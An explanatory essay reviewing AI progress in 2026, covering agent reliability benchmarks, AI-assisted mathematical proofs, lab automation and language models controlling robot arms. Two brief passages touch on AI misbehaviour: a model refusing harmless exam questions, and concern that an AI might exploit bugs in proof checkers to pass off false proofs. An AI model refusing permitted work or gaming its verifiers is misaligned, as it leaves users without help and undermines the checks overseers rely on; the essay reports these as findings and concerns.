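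In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The main result, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that agents complete 46% of the tasks researchers give them that would take a person two to four hours. The two announcements give very different impressions, but they are compatible, since a system can finish some tasks that would take a person days and still fail about half of the shorter ones.

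The average covers jobs with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, in which they monitor a model's training for problems, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data to argue that METR's chart badly exaggerates what agents can do. He calculates that, at 80% success, forecasts based on METR's trend give horizons 33 times as long as those for the same models at work inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's 46% figure implies that its agents succeed half the time on tasks of perhaps two or three hours, while METR's tests give a 50% horizon of a working week.

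Some of that gap comes from the comparison itself. Naam had to estimate METR horizons from scores on other tests. Researchers also sometimes ask for things that can't be done, such as speeding up code that is already as fast as possible, and a person would fail at those too. But impossible requests would have to be very common to reduce a week to three hours. The likelier explanation is that real tasks come with vague instructions and missing background, problems that METR deliberately removes from its tests. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report found the same general pattern among Claude's users, with Claude succeeding less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

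### Paid work from start to finish

Freelance work is a harder test than delegated research, because the customer wants a finished product and won't correct the agent along the way. In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the *Remote Labor Index*, which tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Models have improved so much since then that this result is only a baseline.

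The newest test of this kind is less severe but still discouraging for anyone hoping to replace an employee. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general AI ability. A draft below that standard can still save hours of work, but a person has to check and finish it.

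It has been surprisingly hard to establish whether AI does save hours. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

People still cite that result, but the AI tools it tested are long obsolete. METR started a second trial later in 2025, but many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and some held back the tasks where they thought it would help most. METR thought AI was probably saving time by then, but didn't trust its measurement.

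In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, all participants used AI to try to make a program for training a model run faster. One group used Claude Opus 4.6 and the other used the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the other group got in eight, making it 1.8 times as fast. The study compared only these two models, so it doesn't show how fast people would have been without either.

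### Easy questions, sixteen times over

An agent has to get simple things right every time before a person can leave it alone. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and the questions in a family differ only in details such as names or layout. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, for sixteen correct answers in total. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they passed 86% of the families. GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most, 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91% of the time on a single try and passed 63% of the families, partly because it refused to answer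 some harmless questions.

If mistakes were purely random, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass 0.97^16 of the families, or about 61%. The real figure is higher because mistakes cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it sometimes got right. A company can find the consistent failures by testing and give those jobs to a person, but it is much harder to plan around a mistake that occurs one time in six.

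Models do worse on the exam than they would on ordinary simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image. Coding agents work mostly with text, and on text-only questions the nine best models passed 83% to 97% of families.

People working alone with pen and paper got 91% of the original questions right on a single try, a lower score than the best models got. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask anyone the same thing sixteen times, so we don't know how many families a person would pass.

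### How fast businesses and jobs are changing

Altman told the podcaster David Senra on August 23, 2026, that he had been wrong about the speed of change. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he expected AI to upend the software industry quickly. Instead, people kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in familiar ways. He now thinks everyone's timetables were too aggressive, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman: We Overestimated How Fast AI Would Change the World* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the interview.

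Altman offered himself as an example. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could handle much of his routine computer work, but he still clicks through his email, copies text between apps and keeps to-do lists as he did twenty years ago. He blamed this partly on habit and partly on products that don't yet make the new way of working easy, as Ifeng's transcript of the interview also shows. He added that he now feels limited less by the models' intelligence than by their lack of information about him and his work. An agent given all of a company's messages might be able to explain why the accountant needs London dates.

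Sales of AI have nevertheless grown fast. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. This growth is consistent with Altman's admission, because a company can spend heavily on AI for its programmers while its purchasing department carries on as before. Revenue figures also don't show whether customers ask AI for advice or have agents do the job.

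Call centers are a good place to look for jobs lost to AI, because the work is conversation, much of it scripted. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, which suggests but doesn't prove that AI caused it. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call center jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

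A 5% fall in almost three years is small for an occupation that many people expected to be among the first to disappear. In the Philippines, one of the industry's main centers, contact centers and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the trade association (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, November 2026).

### Which readings of Altman's sentence are true

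If Altman meant only that someone had demonstrated agents doing cognitive work, he was right when he wrote it. Even o3 could complete programming tasks that would take a professional an hour or more, and it is now clear that agents sometimes do several days' work without help.

Agents are not yet dependable on work of that length. They are most dependable on short jobs with clear instructions and an automatic check, which are common in programming. Unreliable workers also do less harm in programming than in most fields, because tests and reviewers catch many of their errors in time. That probably explains why agents have taken over so much programming even though they still fail about half of the longer tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them.

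AI that helps people with desk work is now widely used, and so are agents in software development, usually with a person directing them. In the rest of the economy, businesses still rarely give an agent a whole job to do unsupervised.

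## Has AI begun to produce new ideas?

Agents are still unreliable on long tasks, but in 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. So AI has contributed to new ideas, at least in mathematics. It is less clear how much of the thinking AI did, and whether the same will happen in sciences that require experiments.

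### What counts as a new insight

An insight counts as new, and as AI's own, if it is absent from the literature, the person using the AI didn't supply the main idea, it is correct, and experts in the field care about it. The last condition is needed because new facts are easy to produce. For example, a computer that multiplies two random 40-digit numbers almost certainly gets a correct answer that nobody had written down before.

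Checking that a result is absent from the literature is hard, and OpenAI got it wrong in October 2025. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. Bloom lists a problem as "open" if he doesn't know of a solution. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, and some of those solutions were years old.

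The mathematician Sawhney typed one of the open problems into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper that had already solved it. He and Mark Sellke, who worked at OpenAI, then found old solutions to nine more in the same way. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post, but The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers had already echoed it.

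Over the following months, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly by searching the literature. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but the fact that a problem was listed as open is weak evidence that its solution is new.

There are two ways around this. One is to test AI on problems whose solutions nobody has published, as a project called First Proof does. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes how 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade its problem set. Across four AI systems, seven of the ten problems got a passing grade. The other way is to rely on problems so famous that a solution could hardly have gone unnoticed. Most of the results below are of this second kind.

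Outsiders often can't tell whether the user supplied the main idea. Epoch AI keeps a set of open problems for testing AI and counts one as "solved by AI" only if the core ideas unambiguously came from the AI. It refused to count one solved problem because a coauthor said nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning, and another said people had made some of the most important decisions.

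### Why mathematics came first

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem each time it tries. After 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But that is only useful if somebody can find the good proof among some 297 bad ones, many of which will look convincing. A computer that can check proofs makes this almost free. (Real attempts aren't independent, and a model may fail on a hard problem in the same way every time.)

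The most widely used checker is Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, a number can be defined as even if it equals some whole number added to itself. To prove that the sum of two even numbers, a = r + r and b = s + s, is even, a model must supply a whole number that gives a + b when added to itself. If the model supplies r + s, the small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, confirms that the result follows from the rules of arithmetic. If it supplies r × s, the kernel rejects the proof.

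AI companies can also use this kind of feedback in training. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests this as one reason that models went from making almost no discoveries in early 2025 to making many in 2026. Earlier models had learned mainly from what people had written, but developers had begun to train newer ones on whether their answers worked.

A kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, so the checking of Alpöge's proof had several parts, described in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had vetted it long before. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem exactly matched Mathlib's version. Then several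 programs, written by different people in different languages, checked the proof itself.

The last of these steps mattered more than it would have a year earlier. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, as AI got very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof, though Breitner knows of no agent that has tried without being told to. He responded by writing a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept false proofs, and the Lean community used it to check the Riemann proof.

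### The idea behind the Riemann proof

A simple formula estimates the number of primes below x. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate is never much larger than √x. For x = 10^24, there are about 18 sextillion primes, and the estimate would be off by at most about a trillion (10^12), ignoring smaller factors. In October, OpenAI had released a weaker result, that the error is at most about x^(7/8). For the same x, that allows an error of 10^21, a billion times as large.

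Alpöge's proof derives from an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who was working on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. In arithmetic on a clock with p hours, where p is prime, an equation such as y² = x³ − 2 has about p solutions. The simpler hypothesis limits the error in that estimate to a small multiple of √p.

Stepanov's trick is to construct a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution. For example, (x − 3)² has a zero at x = 3 that counts twice. A polynomial can have only a limited number of zeros, counting repeats. Suppose this one can have at most p√p + cp, for some fixed number c, and each solution accounts for √p of them. Dividing by √p shows that there can be at most p + c√p solutions, which is the limit we wanted. A related argument shows that there can't be many fewer.

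This doesn't carry over to ordinary whole numbers, which have nothing like a repeated zero. A function has a repeated zero where both it and its rate of change are zero, but a rate of change makes little sense for a number like 7. Alpöge writes that the new proof replaces repeated zeros with theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. The proof chains many lifts, each replacing one repetition. For primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which matches the √p repetitions in Stepanov's argument.

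Alpöge had already combined two ideas, one of them new, in a toy version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the setting where they might work in full. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". He had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, and he worked on it with Claude for months. The result easily passes the tests of novelty, correctness and interest, but it would be hard to classify by Epoch's standard because some of the core ideas were Alpöge's.

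Understanding the proof will take longer than checking it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that versions in ordinary mathematical prose were more than 250,000 pages long. Alpöge expected others to simplify the proof quickly, and a version with only 76,000 lines of Lean appeared on November 25. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes computer checks that confirmed the proof.

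### Results with less human help

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI says that almost all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took about three hours of computing and cost between $100 and $1,000. The weaker result on primes was an exception and probably took far more.

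One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems whose best solution is hard to find. One such problem is dividing a school into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. A fast method can guarantee separating about 88% as many pairs as the best possible division. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

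The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. In messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026), she complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help. She also wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", built in a way unlike the codes that people had tried. A prompt seems unlikely to have supplied that idea. But OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account for most of them.

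Later in October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had used as an assumption. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which you must set n switches to meet a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, which is about 10^30 for 100 switches. Cleverer methods multiply the work by less than two for each extra switch, but the hypothesis was that no method could avoid exponential growth. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's AI found a method that avoids it, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

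Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. This is Anthropic's account of its own model, but two companies' models reaching a refutation in the same month suggests that it wasn't luck.

In December, Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. When you spin a globe, most points move, but the axis stays where it is. A bounded linear operator is a well-behaved way of moving the points of a space. The problem is whether every such operator on a space with infinitely many dimensions (a separable complex Hilbert space) similarly carries some smaller closed part of the space into itself. The paper constructs an operator for which no such part exists, apart from the single point zero. According to *Has an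 artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, and people came in afterwards to confirm it.

In all these cases, people at least chose the problem, which is part of research too. The AI results also built on earlier work by others, which can cause bitter disputes about credit. OpenAI's agents reached their solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, but *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) points to the human research that came before. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, were working on a rival proof at the time.

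### New ideas or new combinations

Some of the results seem to recombine old ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his favorite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He said he was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative". Leech and colleagues note that the paper with the weaker result on primes describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Yet another mathematician, Tim Santens, had thought such a result "complete science fiction".

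Disqualifying these results for that would be odd, because human mathematicians work in much the same way. Terence Tao, one of the most respected mathematicians, said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because solving them should take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A new connection is a combination of old ideas. AI has less often shown the ability to invent concepts and questions that a whole field then adopts, which is closer to what Hassabis's Einstein Test requires. Recognizing such an invention may also take years.

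### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

Single results can mislead because companies announce their successes. At the start of August, OpenAI presented solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company hadn't said how many other problems its model had failed to solve. The number of attempts is known for the October release, in which the model tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372, or roughly 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of those 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems tried.

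A better way to avoid this bias is to list problems without regard to what AI has solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before early December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

Ranking conjectures by how often they are mentioned measures fame rather than difficulty, and it favors conjectures with a name, especially ones that other papers use as assumptions. The count also doesn't show who had the ideas, because the recently solved problems include both ones that AI solved alone and ones that people solved with a lot of help from AI. But neither limitation explains a jump of this size.

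The same analysis tests the common suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples. A single exception would refute the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and a machine might find one by trying enough candidates. Proving that no exception exists seems to require more understanding. The suspicion looked reasonable in August, when METR had found three problems on famous lists that people had solved with AI that year. In each case, the AI had refuted a conjecture or constructed an object that many people doubted existed.

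It looks much weaker now. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 21% (78 of 372). A counterexample can also take a great deal of insight, as the one for invariant subspaces presumably did.

A subtler worry is that the famous problems AI solves are just the ones that happen to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis answers this worry, because people had named that problem in advance as the one to watch (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). This is a good point about mathematics, but we can't infer from it that AI will do as well in fields where answers are harder to check.

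### Codes, software and the choice of experiments

Cryptography is close to mathematics, but its results have practical consequences. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would resist attack by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2^128 steps, so halving its strength to 64 bits cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 18 quintillion.

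One researcher had worked with the model, Claude Mythos Preview, which ran for 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. Some of the human guidance was very general. Willison quotes a prompt that told the model not to look for "low hanging fruit". HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, a clear sign that experts accepted the finding. HAWK was not yet in use, so the discovery did no damage.

The rate of discovery has changed most in ordinary software. METR counted 39 newly disclosed security flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, in 2026 up to early August, compared with six in all of 2025. AI definitely found 18 of the 39. Most such flaws are minor as ideas, but they are real, were previously unknown, and matter to the software's maintainers.

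METR found no such acceleration in attempts to make algorithms faster, such as a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Timing an algorithm is as easy as checking a proof with Lean, so easy checking can't be the whole reason that AI discovers more in some fields. METR suggests that people may have spent much more money on finding security flaws, that some problems may suit AI better, and that AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret. If secrecy is the main reason, the public record understates how much AI has discovered.

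In most research, the difficult choice is which experiment to run. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI models and people make this choice in *TasteVal* (October 2026), using eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model or person designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, which separated judgment from programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

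This is a strong result because the comparison is with the best expert each time, and it matters for forecasts that rely on AI improving itself. But the AI did not choose the eight problems, and all the experiments ran on computers. METR's November tests of research judgment are also a reason for caution.

### Discovery in the laboratory

In biology, chemistry and materials science, an idea has little value until someone has tested it physically. One of the clearer cases from 2026 is an experiment OpenAI described in February in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins using machinery extracted from cells, which avoids having to keep the cells alive. Its cost depends on the mixture of ingredients, and there are too many possible mixtures to test them all.

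OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed a batch of mixtures for making a protein, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein was 40% below the previous best. The laboratory's measurements confirmed the result, and no user could have supplied the winning recipe. But it is an improvement to a known process, and OpenAI demonstrated it for only one protein. People still had to prepare the ingredients and improve the procedures.

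Errors in laboratory results can also be hard to spot. In 2023, researchers reported that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. A group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reexamined the X-ray measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new. The software had misread some of the patterns, and many of the samples were probably compounds that chemists already knew. This resembles the Erdős episode, but specialists took months to establish what had gone wrong, whereas Lean would have rejected a bad proof at once.

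The slow pace of the physical world, one of the limits on Amodei's list, restricts how much AI can speed up research by thinking faster. Suppose a project needs ten weeks of thinking and ten weeks of laboratory work. If AI reduces the thinking to almost nothing, the project still takes ten weeks, so it goes only twice as fast. If better judgment also cut the number of experiments by a factor of 2.3, as in TasteVal, the laboratory work would take a little over four weeks and the project would go 4.6 times as fast. Nobody has shown that the TasteVal figure holds for biology, but the example shows why choosing experiments well may be worth more than having many ideas.

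So discovery in these sciences depends partly on machines that can handle objects, which Altman placed a year later in his sequence, but it can proceed without general-purpose robots. The robots in an automated laboratory are mostly single-purpose machines that move liquids and plastic plates along fixed routes, and companies have sold them for decades. An AI can instruct a technician to do work that these machines can't, like operating on a mouse or finding the leak in a vacuum pump. General-purpose robots would make this work cheaper and let it continue overnight, but experiments on mice would still have to wait for the mice to grow.

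### Whether 2026 was the right year

The first systems that could "figure out novel insights" arrived before Altman forecast them. In May 2025, a month before his essay, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. In this system, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also made one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%.

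If Altman meant that AI would produce some new and correct result, his forecast had therefore come true before he published it. The more interesting reading is that AI would find things experts consider important, without a person supplying the main idea. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* judged that this had happened in mathematics by July 2026, and the results since then leave little doubt. On that reading, Altman named the right year, and the results were much bigger than he seems to have expected.

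It makes little sense to expect AI to make discoveries as dependably as a coding agent might fix bugs, since no mathematician solves most of the open problems they try. But people need to be able to trust the results AI does produce. OpenAI had withdrawn three of its October papers and repaired 14 others within days. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and at that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

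The evidence for Altman's forecast is much weaker in laboratory science, where it is mostly improvements like the one at Ginkgo. The forecast didn't name a field, so results in mathematics are enough to make it true. But in the same essay Altman also expected AI to bring scientific progress that changes people's lives, and Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results.

The order of events fits Altman's sequence less well than the dates do. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis when it still couldn't be trusted to finish an afternoon's programming, whereas his sequence suggests that it would master the ordinary tasks of a profession before going beyond them. How hard a task is for people turned out to be a poor guide to what AI would do first. Whether the answer could be checked clearly and easily seems to have mattered more.

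## How AI models control robots, and how well

Until 2026, people who wanted a robot to handle varied objects nearly always trained a policy for it. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead connected OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to a pair of simulated robot arms. The model completed more tasks than any of 40 trained policies, but it still failed more than three-quarters of the time. On real arms, it made so many unsafe movements that the researchers stopped the tests.

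How soon robots follow after desk work depends partly on whether a model that gets better at programming also gets better at moving a gripper. If it does, robots could improve as fast as coding agents have. If it only gets better at knowing what the gripper should do, someone still has to separately solve how to move it.

### Three ways to control a robot

The standard tool for manipulation (moving and changing objects with arms, grippers or hands) is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. A VLA is a robot policy trained to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model that already connects pictures and words, then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks. Many of the recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. The finished policy uses the current camera images to produce a short run of movements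 (50 steps in one common setup), then repeats the process with new images. Huang suggested roughly this approach when he proposed training a model to produce tokens that stand for movements.

A VLA is fast, and it learns things that are hard to put into words, such as how a hand should approach a handle. But it often fails when the room or the instruction differs from those in the recordings it was trained on.

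In layered control, a general-purpose model plans the work and calls trained skills to do it. Asked to clear a table, it might call a grasping skill, check the camera to see whether the cup is in the gripper, and then call a carrying skill. Some skills can be ordinary programs. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), one AI agent writes such programs, such as one for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. A frontier model then chooses which to run from those that pass a validation step. This saves time because the model makes one choice per complete motion instead of one at every small step.

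In direct control, the general-purpose model chooses the robot's movements, with no trained policy in between. An ordinary controller still keeps the motors steady, because a language model is much too slow for that. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a July study from Anthropic, estimated that steering a four-legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 decisions per second, while the models tested made one every few seconds. One robot can switch between direct control and other arrangements within a single task, according to Grid Robotics' survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026).

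### One cycle of direct control

In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, Astra has to pick up a pair of scissors. The robot has two arms, each with a two-jawed gripper. One camera looks down from the robot's head, and each wrist has another. At the start of a cycle, Astra receives the instruction, the three images and the current position of both grippers. It has to estimate from the images where the scissors are and how far away.

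Astra outputs numbers that can set each gripper's position (three numbers, in meters), angle (three more) and opening (one, from 0 for closed to 1 for open). For example, it might move the right gripper to a point ten centimeters above the scissors' hinge, pointing straight down with the jaws open.

A motor can't follow that command, because it only turns one joint. Software therefore has to work out which joint angles would put the gripper in the requested place, a calculation known as inverse kinematics. Suppose an arm with two 30-centimeter segments moves in a vertical plane, and its target is 30 centimeters in front of the shoulder and 30 above it. The arm can hold its first segment level and bend the elbow 90 degrees upward, or point the first segment straight up and bend the elbow 90 degrees forward. Both reach the target, so the software has to choose one. If the target is 70 centimeters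 away, there is no solution, because the arm is only 60 centimeters long. A real arm with six joints poses the same problem with more angles. The calculation uses geometry and involves no learning.

Next, the software checks the request. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, it refuses a target that is out of range and sends Astra an error message. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which used real arms, also limited how far an arm could move in one action so that it couldn't lunge at anything. The arm then moves, the cameras take new pictures, Astra receives them with a report of how far the gripper ended up from its target, and the cycle repeats.

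This feedback lets Astra fix some of its mistakes. In one test, Zhang and colleagues reversed the coordinates without explaining the change. After a few moves, the wrist camera showed the near edge of the table. Astra noted that it had confused forward with back, changed direction, and picked up the scissors on its nineteenth call.

### Astra against forty trained policies

The main test used RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, ranging from stacking bowls to plugging in a charger. Astra tried each task 50 times and completed the whole task in 22.48% of all attempts. The best trained policy, DM0.5, had a success rate of 19.34%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, using the same controls as Astra, had a success rate of 0.88%.

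RoboDojo divides its tasks into five groups, and the average weights each group equally. The table compares Astra with whichever of the 40 trained policies did best in each group.

| Group of tasks | Astra | Best trained policy in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization (familiar tasks, some in altered scenes) | 30.5% | 17.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 20.4% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3% | 32.3% |
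| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 4.4% |

Astra leads in only two groups, but it comes first overall because no single policy is good at everything. Combining the best policy from each group would have given an average of 24.3%. The differences on single tasks are even larger. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into position in 60% of attempts, while no trained policy reached 1%. But it never got test tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts.

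The open-ended group has no training demonstrations, so a trained policy has nothing to imitate, while Astra can at least work out what the instruction means. For a general-purpose robot, which has to follow instructions it has never had before, this group's 31% against 4% is probably the most important comparison in the table.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair, though, because Astra also received a text from the benchmark's wiki. The text described each task and how it was scored, and gave general advice, such as using the idle arm's camera to look around. The trained policies had only the short instruction. Zhang and colleagues didn't rerun them with the extra text, so it's unknown whether it would have helped. Policies trained on one-line commands might have gained little from it. The text can't be the main reason for Astra's score, because GPT-5.5 received it too and still failed almost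 every time.

Other teams have since published very different RoboDojo scores for Astra. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 26.9%. Grid Robotics lists 46.9% with a library of agent-written tools, and 85.0% with general tools and about a page of guidance for each task. Some of these gains depend on information that a real robot wouldn't have. In one experiment, the better system's average score fell from 83.2 to 63.5 when the agents' tools stopped revealing whether a task had succeeded. A RoboDojo score for Astra therefore means very little without the test conditions.

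Zhang and colleagues also connected Astra to real robot arms, but halted the tests after it repeatedly ordered unsafe movements and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. They kept recordings of 33 attempts at 12 tasks. Only one attempt, at stacking bowls, fully succeeded. The sample is too small and selective to give a success rate, but the tests show that Astra's lead in simulation didn't make it safe to use on hardware.

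### Nine models on real arms

In the most systematic test on real hardware so far, Leet and colleagues had nine frontier models control the same two-armed robot on six tasks from RoboDojo, including capping a pen and putting three objects in a safe. Each model had 20 attempts per task and at most 40 actions per attempt. The paper's title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that depend on human expertise.

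The best mean score was 48.4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Claude Opus 5.5 0.13 points behind. Scores included partial credit, and the strongest models got about halfway through most tasks but seldom finished one. In the task with the safe, for example, putting one object inside earned 25%, putting in all three earned 75%, and closing the lid brought the score to 100%. A model kept its credit for a step even if it later undid it.

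Stacking bowls was an exception. The five stronger models completed that task in at least 70% of attempts. The bowls were wider than the gripper, so the robot had to pinch the thin wall of a bowl, but the gripper gave the same reading whether it held the wall or nothing. The stronger models partly made up for the missing sense of touch with better reasoning, lifting the bowl a little to see whether it came along. The weaker ones often took the reading to mean they had missed, let go of a bowl they were holding and tried again.

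It didn't help with standing up bottles. In 180 attempts, the models stood one bottle upright six times and never managed two. The bottles were so far from the robot's base that the arm had to stretch almost completely to reach them, which left few angles from which it could grip and turn a bottle. In other tasks, a single mistake ended the attempt, as when Opus 5.5 squeezed the curved cap of a pen and shot it out of reach.

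The robots were also slow. Leet and colleagues measured speed in subtasks, such as getting one object into the safe. In July, the fastest model completed 12.4 subtasks per hour. By September, Astra completed 54.4, or about one every 66 seconds. Part of that gain came from using OpenAI's fastest service, which cost $4.51 per subtask. On the ordinary service, Astra completed 31.5 per hour at $1.67 each. The cheapest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cost $0.38 per subtask but took more than four minutes for each one. At Astra's fastest rate, filling the safe and closing it would take over four minutes and cost about $18.

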